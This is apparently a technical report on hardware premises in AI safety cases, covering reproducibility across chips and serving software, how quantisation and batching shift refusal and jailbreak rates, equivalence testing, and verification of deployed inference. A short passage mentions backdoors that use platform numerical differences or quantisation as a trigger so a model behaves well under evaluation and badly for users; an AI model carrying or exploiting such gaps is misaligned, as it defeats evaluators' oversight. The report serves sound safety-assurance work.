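Google estimated a silent corruption event every week or two when training Gemini on TPUs, so the problem isn't confined to GPUs. Nobody can turn that estimate into a rate per chip without the number of chips and the hours they ran.

NVIDIA's results on error patterns may not apply to TPUs either. The regular spacing that Tung and colleagues found probably comes from the way a GPU groups its threads into warps, which TPUs don't have. A broken cell in a TPU's grid of multipliers would affect the numbers that pass through it, which could produce a different pattern. A team that deploys on TPUs needs a failure rate from Google or from its own monitoring, and fault tests designed for TPUs.

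### Faults that somebody causes on purpose

The rates in this section cover only accidental faults. People can also cause faults deliberately, for instance by disturbing a chip's power supply or by accessing memory in patterns that flip neighbouring bits.

An accidental fault is as likely to hit an unimportant calculation as a critical one, but an attacker can choose the target and the moment, and can try again after a failure. A rate of one accidental incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours is therefore not evidence that attacks are unlikely to succeed. If an attacker could get physical access to the machine or run programs on it, the safety case needs a separate premise about security, backed by evidence about who has access and which attacks the hardware resists.

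## Carrying test results from one hardware configuration to another

A safety evaluation measures a model in one configuration. A developer might test on H100s with 16-bit weights, while users get their answers from TPUs, from another company's servers or from a 4-bit copy on a laptop. To apply the test result to those users, a safety case needs an extra premise:

1. Test result: in configuration A, the model gives harmful answers to at most a share r of a certain kind of prompt.
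2. Transfer premise: in configuration B, that share is at most m higher.
3. Conclusion: in configuration B, the share is at most r + m.

If r is 2% and m is 1 percentage point, the conclusion is 3%. Leaving m out of a safety case amounts to assuming it is zero. That would be correct if both configurations returned the same bits, but the reproducible kernels described earlier guarantee this mostly within one type of chip. In other cases, the team has to measure m.

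### How one rounding step changes an answer

A language model gives every possible next token a score, and each token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. Yuan and colleagues give an example in which two temperature-zero runs of the same model on the same question produced identical text up to a certain token and then split:

| Next token | Probability in one run | Probability in the other run |
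|---|---|---|
| know | 49.75% | 46.64% |
| have | 43.91% | 46.65% |
| need | 3.18% | 3.39% |

These numbers are consistent with a change of one rounding step. Neighbouring bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart, and e raised to 0.125 is about 1.133, which is also the ratio of 49.75 to 43.91. The score of "know" was therefore probably one step above that of "have" in one run and equal to it in the other.

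Once a rounding difference had changed one token, the two runs were continuing different texts, so their answers could keep diverging even if no other rounding difference mattered. Most rounding differences don't change the token, because one candidate is usually much more likely than the others. Reasoning models are more likely to diverge because they write out long working, often thousands of tokens, before they answer. Yuan and colleagues also found that these models' top two candidates for the next token are often almost equally likely.

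### Changes in accuracy and length

Yuan and colleagues ran four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters at temperature zero in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They ran each configuration in bfloat16, float16 and float32. The table shows the standard deviation across the 12 configurations on two sets of mathematics problems, AIME'24 and MATH500. The first two models in the table are reasoning models.

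| Model | AIME'24 accuracy, bfloat16 | AIME'24 accuracy, float32 | MATH500 accuracy, bfloat16 | AIME'24 answer length, bfloat16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 points | 0 | 1.04 points | 9,190 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 points | 0 | 1.59 points | 9,349 tokens |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 points | 0 | 0.83 points | 211 tokens |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 points | 0 | 0.94 points | 119 tokens |

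The 9.15 points is a standard deviation, so the gap between the best and worst configurations was larger. But AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500, accuracy varied by about one point, even though the text of the answers differed across configurations for more than 90% of the problems. In float32, the text differed for 2.2% of the problems.

Running everything in float32 roughly doubles the memory and time. Yuan and colleagues offer a compromise that stores the weights in bfloat16 and converts them to float32 just before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than full float32 and is nearly as repeatable. But testing in float32 helps a safety case only if users also get float32. If they get bfloat16, the test is easy to repeat but covers a configuration that nobody uses.

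The serving software can affect test results more than the chip does. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran identical weights through six serving programs on one H100, with a batch size of one. On a set of school mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 78.47% in the reference program and 61.87% in Ollama, a popular program for running models locally. When they repeated this test on an L40, each program's score was within 0.7 points of its H100 score.

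Most of the 16.6-point gap came from hidden defaults. Ollama added an extra start-of-text marker to each prompt and penalised repeated words, a penalty that damages step-by-step working. Removing the penalty alone raised the score by 11.67 points. Differences in arithmetic had smaller effects, up to about 3.5 points on a science test with 198 questions. In LMDeploy, another of the programs, a race between threads determined which token was chosen when two had exactly equal scores.

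Someone who uses a published score in a safety case may not be able to tell which software produced it. Pape and colleagues looked at 2,257 papers that used locally run language models but released no code, and found that only 36% named the program used to run the models.

### Refusal in different configurations

Much less evidence exists about refusal and other safety behaviour. No published study appears to compare a model's refusals across types of chip. The available measurements cover changes to the serving program, batch size or number format, in models with at most about 8 billion parameters.

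Pape and colleagues included one safety test, a standard set of jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get a model to comply with requests it would normally refuse). The attacks' success rate against DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B varied by 8.9 percentage points between serving programs, while Llama 3.1 8B resisted the attacks consistently. The researchers traced the causes of differences only on mathematics and science questions, so it isn't clear how much of this variation came from differences in arithmetic and how much from hidden default settings.

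Batch size, which can change the order of additions, has a small effect on safety test results. Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, tested three small models in batches of different sizes. An automatic scorer found that 0.51% of safety labels changed, but when Kadadekar read 63 of the changed answers, only 17 showed a real change in behaviour. The rest were mostly refusals in different words. Kadadekar estimates the corrected rate at about 0.16%. In a larger test with automatic scoring, the rate ranged from 0 to 2.39% across 15 models, and more of the changes were towards refusal than away from it.

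Kadadekar also reran 55 of the suspect cases on an H100. Under ordinary vLLM, 22 labels changed when the batch changed, but none did with batch-invariant kernels.

*Quantisation*, which stores weights in fewer bits, can have far larger effects. Kadadekar's *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (2026) covers 51 combinations of model and number format. In nine of them, text quality held steady or improved while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. A team that checked only quality would have approved the worst of these, a 4-bit version of Llama 3.2 1B.

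Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, found that quantization changed compliance with harmful requests in both directions. On 400 jailbreak prompts, a 4-bit Llama 3.2 3B complied 34.8% of the time, compared with 45.0% for the original. It also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it had not become better at recognising harm. A 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue a harmful answer that Kaya had started for it. The increase was 6.2 points when scored by an automatic judge and 19.4 points (95% interval 6 to 33) when scored by Kaya.

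Kaya tested whether any disturbance of that size would have the same effect by shuffling the rounding errors among the weights or replacing them with random noise. On average, these changes had very little effect on refusal. The effect therefore depends on the particular rounding errors, so two 4-bit copies of one model can behave differently. Checking how well a copy predicts ordinary text doesn't reveal the problem. With half the real rounding error added to its weights, Llama's predictions were almost unchanged, but it already complied 5.8 points less often.

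The two researchers' results for one method, AWQ, are hard to reconcile. Kadadekar's AWQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused 22.7 points less often than the original, while Kaya's copy showed no clear change on jailbreak prompts. They used different prompts and builds, so a developer can't predict from either result how a third AWQ copy will behave. Each study was also done by a single researcher who relied mainly on automatic judges. The studies are good evidence that a 4-bit copy needs its own safety tests, but they only weakly indicate how much a large model would change.

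### Three faults at Anthropic

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes faults that made supposedly equivalent configurations behave differently. Anthropic serves its Claude models on NVIDIA GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, and aims to give users the same quality on all of them. In August and September 2025, three faults overlapped:

| Fault | Effect | How long it lasted |
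|---|---|---|
| Routing error | Some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer texts | From 5 August; Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September and finished the rollout on 18 September |
| Wrong setting on TPU servers | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, and obvious errors in code | 25 to 28 August for Opus 4 and 4.1, and until 2 September for Sonnet 4 |
| TPU compiler bug | The most probable token sometimes dropped out | About ten days for Haiku 3.5, until 4 September; possibly until 12 September for Opus 3 |

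Engineers had noticed signs of the compiler bug in December 2024, when their TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token at temperature zero. The model computed probabilities in bfloat16, but a default setting had let the compiler move some operations to float32. As a result, operations that should have agreed on the top token were comparing different numbers. The engineers added a workaround.

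In August 2025, Anthropic fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, believing it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in a fast, approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. The method was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results, although the same code worked on a CPU. The error could appear or disappear depending on which operations ran before and after the method and whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic switched to an exact method.

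Anthropic's benchmarks, safety evaluations and small trial releases did not catch the problems. The company says that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so test scores barely changed, and that the scores were noisy. It also says that symptoms differed between platforms, which made users' complaints look random, and that privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read.

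Averaging over all the servers can hide faults like these. The routing error initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if it had lowered accuracy on those requests by 50 percentage points, the overall average would have fallen by only 0.4 points. A test aimed at the affected servers would have shown the full 50-point drop. The choice of platform also matters. Neither TPU fault affected the versions of Claude that other companies hosted, so an evaluation through Amazon's service would have missed both.

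Anthropic describes lower quality and gives no figures for refusal. But the case shows that a company with strict equivalence standards can take weeks to notice that its configurations differ.

### Testing a transfer claim

A team can support a transfer premise in four steps:

1. Decide how large a difference would matter, before running anything.
2. Run the same prompts in both configurations, with the batch sizes, sampling settings and software defaults that users will get.
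3. Label the answers without knowing which configuration produced them, and count the prompts whose labels differ in each direction.
4. Check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

The margin has to suit the rate being measured. Kaya used 5 points, which is reasonable when a model complies with 45% of jailbreaks. If a model gives harmful answers to 2% of prompts, a 5-point margin would allow that rate to more than triple.

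Many teams skip the interval, test only whether the difference is statistically significant, and conclude that the configurations are equivalent if it isn't. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) rejects this reasoning because an evaluation with few enough prompts will never detect a difference. It recommends two one-sided tests, one to rule out an increase as large as the margin and the other to rule out an equally large decrease. With each test at the 5% level, this is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval for the difference fits inside the margin.

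Suppose a team tests 2,000 harmful prompts with a margin of 1 point. The model gives a harmful answer to 40 prompts in both configurations, to 18 only in the tested one and to 26 only in the one that users get. The rates are 2.9% and 3.3%, so the difference is 0.4 points. If b and c are the two counts of prompts that changed and n is the number of prompts, the standard error is

√(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

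which here is about 0.33 points. The 90% interval is the difference plus or minus 1.645 standard errors, or −0.1 to +0.9. It fits inside the margin, though only just. The table compares this invented result with smaller and larger evaluations that have similar rates.

| Prompts | Harmful only in tested configuration | Harmful only in users' configuration | 90% interval, in points | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 1 point? |
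|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 3 | −1.3 to +2.3 | No (p = 1.0) | Not shown |
| 2,000 | 18 | 26 | −0.1 to +0.9 | No (p = 0.29) | Yes |
| 20,000 | 180 | 260 | +0.2 to +0.6 | Yes (p = 0.0002) | Yes |

The absence of a significant difference means very little with 200 prompts, because the true increase could be 2 points. With 20,000, the difference is almost certainly real but smaller than the team decided would matter. For example, in *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, four models scored significantly differently in the two languages, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, well within a margin of 10.

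Tests for a difference are still useful for warning of problems. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) presents one that can detect a 0.3% drop in accuracy, and suggests using it to catch bugs in new kernels.

Comparing results prompt by prompt is more precise because each prompt's difficulty cancels out. If the team with 2,000 prompts had compared only the two overall rates, its interval would have been −0.5 to +1.3 and the test would have failed.

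The number of prompts a team needs depends on q, the share of prompts whose labels differ between configurations, and m, the margin. If the configurations have the same true rate, the team needs about 8.6 × q/m² prompts for an 80% chance of showing that the rates match to within m. In the example, q is 2.2% and m is 1 percentage point, so the team needs about 1,900 prompts. If q were 10%, it would need about 8,600. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would multiply either number by a hundred.

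It isn't unusual for 10% of labels to change. When Kaya compared each original model with an 8-bit copy, the labels changed for 3% to 10% of prompts, but the changes nearly cancelled out and no rate moved by more than 1.2 points. Testers who first run a comparison like this, using a change that should be harmless, can see how much of the later variation is ordinary. A person should also read a sample of the changed labels, because most of those Kadadekar read were scoring errors.

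The formulas assume that the prompts are independent. Twenty rewordings of one question count as far fewer than twenty prompts, so the calculation should treat them as a group.

### Behaviour too rare to see in a test

Some failures are so serious that the acceptable rate is close to zero, and a careful team may see none in testing. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/n. A team that sees no failures in 3,000 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. One failure would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

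The bound applies only to the configuration and the kind of prompts that the team tested. A transfer premise with an ordinary margin doesn't extend it usefully. If r is 0.1% and m is 1 point, the conclusion for the other configuration is 1.1%, eleven times the original bound. It also holds with less confidence, because both parts have to be right. (If each has 95% confidence, the sum has at least 90%.)

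The standard error formula is also misleading when neither configuration produces a failure. Both b and c are then zero, so the formula gives an interval of zero width, as though the team had proved that the two configurations were identical.

Repeating the 3,000 trials in the configuration that users will get is better, because it gives a bound of 0.1% there without assuming that results carry over from another configuration. The trials should cover the range of batch sizes in real use, since 3,000 runs with a batch size of one could all miss a bug like the one in Anthropic's TPU code. They also need to be independent, so ten attempts at each of 300 prompts don't count as 3,000 trials of the whole range of prompts.

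This approach can't establish very low failure rates, because a bound of one in a million would take 3 million trials without a failure. A team can at least focus its testing where failures are more likely. Across the 15 models in Kadadekar's batching study, those whose text changed most with batch size also tended to have the most changes in safety labels, with a correlation of 0.91. Counting changes in text takes much less work than looking for rare failures.

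These statistics don't cover differences that somebody planted. Pape and colleagues cite recent work on backdoors that use numerical differences between platforms as a trigger, so a model could behave well on the evaluator's chip and badly on the user's. Kaya cites similar attacks that take effect when somebody quantises the model. Ordinary test prompts may never set off such a backdoor. If the weights come from an untrusted source, the safety case needs separate evidence about who trained them.

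### When a small average shift matters

A difference within the margin can still be a problem for a large service. If the service receives 100,000 harmful requests a day, a rise of 0.1 percentage points means 100 more harmful answers a day.

The extra failures may also fall in one category. In the example with 2,000 prompts, the users' configuration produced eight more harmful answers than the tested one. If 50 of the prompts were about biological weapons and all eight extra answers were to those prompts, the rate of harmful answers on that topic would be 16 percentage points higher, while the overall rate would be 0.4 points higher.

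In Kadadekar's batching study, changing which other requests shared a batch had no detectable effect on the overall rate, though the test could have missed a shift of up to 4.7 points. But 28 of the 31 answers that changed became less safe, a pattern that was not visible in the average. This result justifies further testing, but it does not yet show how real services behave, because there were so few cases and shared batches were confirmed for only 22% of them.

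Changes between configurations that cancel out in the average can still help an attacker who can try several configurations, for instance by sending one prompt to different providers. In the worked example, 58 prompts got a harmful answer in the tested configuration and 66 in the users' configuration, but 84 got a harmful answer in at least one of the two. A team that serves a model in several configurations should therefore report this combined count alongside the average, and set a separate, tighter margin for each category where a single harmful answer could be serious.

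## Keeping the hardware premises true after deployment

A hardware premise covers one configuration, but operators often change configurations by updating drivers, replacing broken chips and moving work to newer ones. Unless somebody is responsible for checking each change against the premise records, the safety case will eventually describe a configuration that is no longer in use.

### Who is responsible for the chip

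Car makers often buy chips from suppliers who don't know which vehicle the chips will go into. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, lets these suppliers develop a chip as a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes conditions of use, for instance that the car will provide a stable voltage and run a self-test at every start, and certifies the chip on that basis. A safety manual lists the assumptions. The car maker must then show that the vehicle meets each one, and if it doesn't, the vehicle or the chip has to change.

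Chips and their software don't automatically come with such a commitment. Under NVIDIA's licence for its DRIVE car software, customers accept that NVIDIA neither designed nor tested the software for uses where a failure could injure someone, unless they have an explicit warranty that it complies with automotive safety standards.

Aircraft makers also use processors that nobody designed for aircraft. Ashmore and Sharp (2020), in *Assurance Argument Elements for Off-the-Shelf, Complex Computational Hardware*, summarise what aviation guidance known as CAST-32A asks for when a processor has several cores:

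- Control the processor's configuration.
- Find the ways in which programs can interfere with one another, for instance by competing for a shared cache, and deal with them.
- Verify the software on the processor that will run it.
- Add protection outside the processor.

European and US regulators have since replaced CAST-32A with formal guidance, AMC 20-193 and AC 20-193. AMC 20-152A, a companion document on complex off-the-shelf devices, also asks aircraft makers to assess a chip's errata, the chip maker's list of known defects.

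Ashmore and Sharp, whose work Britain's Ministry of Defence sponsored, consider the multi-core approach necessary but not sufficient for AI chips, because these chips are far more complex and the guidance protects against chance events but not attackers. They think it is practically impossible to assure such a chip for every program it might run, so the argument must address one deployment. They want its owner to document and justify every configuration setting and to monitor the settings while the system runs. They want the same control over microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor that an update can replace. They also recommend some testing of every individual chip, because manufacturing differences affect timing and power use. The paper reports no experiments, and they describe it as a signpost to a compelling argument.

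A cloud customer can do very little of this, because somebody else controls the settings. A safety case also can't use the contracts as evidence that the chips are reliable. NVIDIA's (2024) driver licence for cloud use forbids life-critical uses without a separate agreement, and Google's terms for US government customers similarly exclude "High Risk Activities". In an older agreement for Dataflow, a data-processing service, Google promises 99.5% uptime and offers credits as the only remedy if it falls short, but a server could meet that target while producing wrong results all month. These terms limit the companies' liability and aren't evidence that the chips are unreliable either.

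Vendors do make some narrower technical promises. The cuBLAS manual, as a user quotes it in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, promises the same bits on every run if the toolkit version, GPU architecture and number of processors on the chip stay the same. The promise does not cover different toolkit versions, and NVIDIA warns against expecting identical bits across architectures. Intel's *Floating Point Conditional Numerical Reproducibility on CPU and GPU* offers a similar promise for Intel's matrix routines on GPUs with the same product name. Such statements belong in the "vendor document" field of a premise record. They promise repeatable results but not accurate ones, so a cuBLAS routine that omitted the last eight terms of a sum every time would still satisfy NVIDIA's promise.

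### Repeating part of the work elsewhere

An operator can check a running system by saving the inputs and outputs of a sample of runs, repeating those runs on another machine and comparing the results. A second chip of the same type can expose a defect in the first. A simulation of the hardware model computes what the proof assumes, so it can also expose differences between the chip and those assumptions. If the chip and the simulation disagree, the chip is faulty, the configuration has changed or the hardware premise is false.

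In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) built such a simulation for the matrix units in three generations of NVIDIA chips. To find the order of addition, they give a group of terms large values that cancel, then replace those values with zeros. If the result is bit-for-bit the same, the unit must finish adding that group before it adds anything else. If it added the small terms outside the group sooner, the large values would push those terms past the last bit that the unit keeps, and the results would differ.

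The simulation matched the GPUs bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices. Its groupings and bit widths for float16 also agree with Khattak and Mikaitis's models. In one example, Badash and colleagues report that an L40S returns 0 for a short float16 sum and an A100 returns 0.0020, but their own model gives 0 for both. An H100 keeps one more bit and would return about 0.0020, so the example may name the wrong chip.

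Hawkeye takes 41 to 53 seconds on a laptop-class CPU to multiply two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, while an A100 at its advertised peak speed takes less than half a millisecond. Hawkeye also covers only matrix multiplication, and Badash and colleagues leave whole models to future work.

In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) emulated a complete language model, Qwen3-4B, on a CPU. The emulator follows each kernel's order of addition and copies the approximations that NVIDIA's circuits use for functions such as exponentials. For one of these functions, it stores the GPU's output for every possible 32-bit input in a 4-gigabyte table. A full pass through the emulated model matched an A100 exactly. On an H100, the emulator failed in one case, where cuBLAS used a closed-source kernel for a short input and 37.9% of the values in one step differed.

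Cankaya also tested ordinary serving software on GPUs, without the emulator, and found that repeated runs gave identical bits if five things stayed the same:

1. The type of GPU.
2. The exact weights, in the format in use.
3. The parallel layout.
4. The software versions, including any custom kernels.
5. The batch size at each step.

The exceptions were some models with integer weights, whose kernels used atomic additions. In one case, turning off vLLM's faster kernel was enough to introduce them. An operator can record the first four items once per deployment and the batch size as a single number at each step.

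### How much to recompute

If a share p of the records is wrong, a random sample of k records misses all the wrong ones with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Cankaya applies this to an operator that misreports 0.1% of its work. A random sample of 3,200 requests would catch the operator 96% of the time, however many requests the service handles. If the model uses 100 billion parameters per token and each request has 6,000 tokens, rerunning the sample would take about 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. Cankaya estimates that this would keep about three server CPUs busy for a day, or at least 30 with the extra work of emulation.

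That allowance may be far too small. At the speed Hawkeye reached, the same job would need roughly 16,000 CPUs. Badash and colleagues hadn't optimised their program, so the true requirement probably lies between the two figures. An A100 at peak speed could repeat the whole sample in about three and a half hours. It makes sense for a company checking its own fleet to repeat most of the sample on a second GPU and emulate only a few runs.

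Sampling works well for detecting a wrong setting or a changed library, because these affect many answers. It is poor at finding rare faults. If a defective chip corrupts one answer in 10 million, a sample of 3,200 answers has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of including a corrupted one. Checks built into the computation, like those in AEGIS, are better at finding such faults.

### Exact comparison or a tolerance

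Exact comparison needs reproducible arithmetic and a full record of the configuration. A verifier who lacks either one has to decide how large a difference to allow.

*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares the tokens themselves. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the provider and the verifier first agree on a random seed. The verifier then runs the finished answer through its own copy of the model, which is faster than generating the answer again, and works out which token it would have chosen at each position. More than 98% of the tokens match. Where they don't, the method scores how far the provider's token fell short of the verifier's choice, then averages the scores over many tokens.

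On three models, this method distinguished a 4-bit copy from the original almost perfectly within about 300 tokens. Detecting 8-bit storage of the model's attention data was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

The method missed smaller deviations when the verifier had to accept several honest configurations. When both A100s and H200s were allowed, its standard score couldn't reliably detect that Qwen3-30B-A3B was running at a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. It also missed a planted bug that picked at random between the top two tokens 1% of the time. Both became detectable when the verifier used the same GPU type, layout and software as the provider. A score that gave more weight to rare, large differences also restored good performance on the mixed hardware.

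Karvonen and colleagues also had to decide which configurations counted as honest. One serving program produced differences about as large as those from 8-bit attention data, so they left it out of their main comparison. Including it would have widened the tolerance enough to make a real change look normal. They measured performance at a false-alarm rate of 1%, so a team checking 100 sound batches a day would average one false alarm a day.

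Other systems set the tolerance differently. *TAO* gives each operation its own, and *IMMACULATE* (2026) measures how far an answer is from a reference run in full precision. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) covers both inference and fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model. Its system uses protected hardware to recompute selected blocks of the work. Skipped training steps and altered data show up as mismatched hashes (short fingerprints of the data), so honest work can't cause a false alarm in those checks. Only the check for tampered weights needs a tolerance. The system detected a substituted model 98.0% of the time in one setting and 79.6% in another.

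Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need to repeat anything. However, Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 44 minutes to prove each token from a 7-billion-parameter model, which is too slow for routine use.

Within one configuration, exact comparison is better than a tolerance because it detects deviations of any size in a repeated run. A mismatch doesn't show whether the change matters for safety, so determining that requires an equivalence test. Comparisons across configurations usually need a tolerance, and the premise record should include the smallest deviation that the check can detect.

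### What attestation shows

Recomputation requires knowing which configuration to reproduce. *Remote attestation* lets a chip report this in a form that is hard to fake. It typically works like this:

1. As the chip starts, a protected part of it computes a hash of the firmware it loads.
2. The verifier sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a private key stored inside it.
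4. The verifier checks the signature against the maker's certificate and compares the hash with a list of approved versions.

In *Part II* of a report on hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe how trusted execution environments (protected areas of a processor) extend verification to the software running on a machine. A verifier can then check much of the configuration in a safety case's premise record without trusting the operator's word. This partly answers the objection that a proof can't establish which machine is in use.

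Attestation doesn't show that the chip computes correctly. A GPU with a broken multiplier can load the approved firmware and sign a valid report. The firmware hash in the report identifies the version but doesn't show that it is free of bugs. A report made at start-up also can't include the batch size, which changes from moment to moment.

The report is also trustworthy only if the chip's private key and firmware are secure. Anyone who extracts the key can sign false reports. An attacker with physical access may be able to replace the firmware and disturb the chip's voltage at the moment it checks the maker's signature. Petrie and Aarne warn that a chip without protection against such voltage changes may accept the replacement. A chip also needs rollback protection, or an attacker could install an old firmware version that has a valid signature and a known security hole.

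These weaknesses matter more to a regulator checking a company with a reason to cheat than to a team looking for accidental changes on its own servers. For the regulator, Petrie and Aarne propose a separate, auditable processor that monitors the AI chip inside a tamper-evident enclosure. They estimate that if chip makers built this processor into their products, the new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier development.

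Turning on protected execution changes the configuration. In Cankaya's tests, the emulator matched an H100 equally well with NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode on and off, so the mode doesn't seem to affect the arithmetic, though it could still affect timing.

### Which changes reopen which premises

A change reopens a premise if the existing evidence might no longer apply. The table gives a starting point for an NVIDIA system.

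| Change | Premises to reopen | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Translation of kernels shipped as PTX, memory isolation, timing | Bitwise comparison on saved inputs, tests of any recompiled kernels with delays, isolation and deadline tests |
| Compiler or custom kernel | Translation, memory ordering, accumulation order | Verification of the new PTX, then tests of the compiled kernel |
| cuBLAS or a similar library | Accumulation order, inclusion of every term | Bitwise comparison and matrices of ones, in every shape the model uses |
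| Firmware | Arithmetic, memory ordering, timing | Bitwise comparison, litmus tests and deadline tests |
| Replacement chip of the same type | Freedom from faults | Screening, and saved inputs with known answers |
| New type of chip | All of them | All the hardware tests and the safety evaluations |
| Batch policy or number of GPUs | Accumulation order, timing | Each prompt alone and in full batches, deadline tests |
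| Number format | Arithmetic, and any proof about the old network | New certificates and safety evaluations |

If the bits differ after any of these changes, the team also needs an equivalence test before it can reuse its evaluation results.

Names and version numbers don't reliably show how much has changed. When Cankaya compared CUDA 12.8 with 12.9 on A100s, every sampled value was identical. But between 11.8 and 12.1, the model's internal values differed by 1% to 5%. On one prompt of 1,134 tokens, two versions of the H100 and an H200 gave identical results. The A100 and A40 gave different results, even though NVIDIA sells both as Ampere chips.

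A premise can also need reopening when the operator has changed nothing. NVIDIA's *cuBLAS Patches* lists a fix for some batched multiplications that could read outside their allotted memory on two families of GPU. Anyone using an affected version on those chips should reopen the record and recheck results the system has already produced. Somebody therefore has to read the vendor's errata regularly. Removing a workaround should also count as a change, since Anthropic exposed its TPU compiler bug by removing one.

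A cloud customer may not be told about these changes. The contract can require notice of them, and the customer can send the same prompts at temperature zero every day and look for differences in the outputs. If the model's weights are public, Karvonen and colleagues' method allows a stricter check against a trusted copy.

Not every reopened premise means that the claim is false. A simple policy distinguishes between suspending a claim and withdrawing it:

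- Suspend the claim for a new configuration until the tests are complete. The old configuration can stay in service if its own evidence still holds.
- Withdraw the claim if a result contradicts the premise and no weaker premise would support the same conclusion.
- Withdraw it too if nobody can establish which configuration is running.

### Working through a driver update

Suppose NVIDIA releases a driver that fixes a security hole, and the delivery robot's team wants to install it. The robot and its test results are again invented, but the driver's behavior is real.

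The CUDA toolkit stays the same, which is normal. CUDA 12 programs can run on Linux drivers from version 525.60.13 onwards, according to NVIDIA's release notes. The steering network uses cuBLAS for its large multiplications and one kernel that the team wrote and ships as PTX. The driver compiles that PTX on the robot and saves the machine code for reuse, as NVIDIA explains in an article for developers. According to NVIDIA, a driver upgrade invalidates the saved copy, so the update would recompile the team's kernel even though nobody had edited it. In the forum thread *JIT Details*, another contributor warns Allen that the machine code may then change.

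The team works through the update in six steps:

1. It reopens three records, for the kernel's translation, the GPU's access to memory and the timing. The records for the matrix unit and cuBLAS stay closed, because the chip and the library file haven't changed.
2. It leaves the robots on the old driver and installs the new one on three test boards.
3. It runs each layer on saved inputs from 10,000 camera images, under both drivers, and compares the bits. The cuBLAS layers match. The team's own kernel differs in the last bit on 212 images.
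4. It compares the machine code and finds that the new compiler has fused a multiplication with the addition after it. The order-independent error bound still holds, but the robots would no longer compute exactly what the testers saw.
5. It goes back to the machine code from the original tests and ships that instead of PTX. All 10,000 images then match. The tests of the kernel with delays don't need repeating, because the code and the chip are the same as before.
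6. It repeats the 100,000 forbidden writes on each board, and the IOMMU blocks them all. In the timing test, the slowest command rises from 41 to 46 milliseconds. The watchdog would still stop the robot after 50, so the safety claim stands, but the team records the smaller margin.

Step 5 works because the driver compiles PTX only if it finds no machine code that suits the chip, as a reply in *Disabling driver code cache and minimize disk activity?* explains. The team also removes the PTX from the program, so on an unexpected type of chip the program will fail to load instead of quietly compiling an untested version. If the team needs to rebuild the kernel later, NVIDIA's *PTX Compiler APIs* let it compile outside the driver and choose the compiler's options.

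The platform engineer approves the new records, and the team updates ten robots before the rest. If attackers were already exploiting the security hole, waiting for these tests could be unsafe, because the claim that the GPU never writes to forbidden memory might already be false on the old driver. The team would then have to withdraw that claim and park the robots until the new driver passed the tests. Later driver updates will be easier to check, since the driver no longer compiles any of the robot's kernels.

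## Combining the premises into one safety argument

A hospital laboratory might use a small neural network, running in float32 on an H100 in a data centre, to read handwritten digits on sample labels. A certifier like Murray's would check each image with a radius of 0.3, and if the check failed, a person would read the label instead.

In the first draft of its safety case, the team writes that the classifier is "provably robust on this GPU". "Robust" needs a stated distance, and it applies only to images that pass the check. "Provably" applies to a theorem about float32 arithmetic, but nobody has proved anything about a physical H100. "This GPU" identifies the chip but not the driver, libraries or settings.

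The team rewrites the claim in three parts:

1. Conditional guarantee: if every operation rounds to the nearest float32 number, and each layer adds up the right products in any order, then an image that passes the check gets the same label as every image within 0.3 of it.
2. Hardware premises: in configuration C, the H100 meets those conditions, except that hardware faults may change up to one answer in ten million.
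3. Conclusion: in configuration C, an image that passes the check gets the same label as every image within 0.3 of it, with the same exception for faults.

The laboratory also needs accuracy tests, because the conclusion doesn't establish that the label is right. If the network labels a 7 as a 1, it may label every nearby image as a 1 too.

### What supports each premise

The team wrote its own kernels because outsiders can't run a verifier on closed libraries such as cuBLAS.

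| Premise | Status | Evidence | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic: the kernels use float32, round to nearest and keep very small results, with reduced-precision matrix modes off | Documented by the vendor and tested | NVIDIA's PTX manual and a test multiplication for each layer | An undocumented exception |
| Accumulation order: the rounding bound covers every order the kernels use | Proved | The order-independent bound | An error in the part of the proof that no machine has checked |
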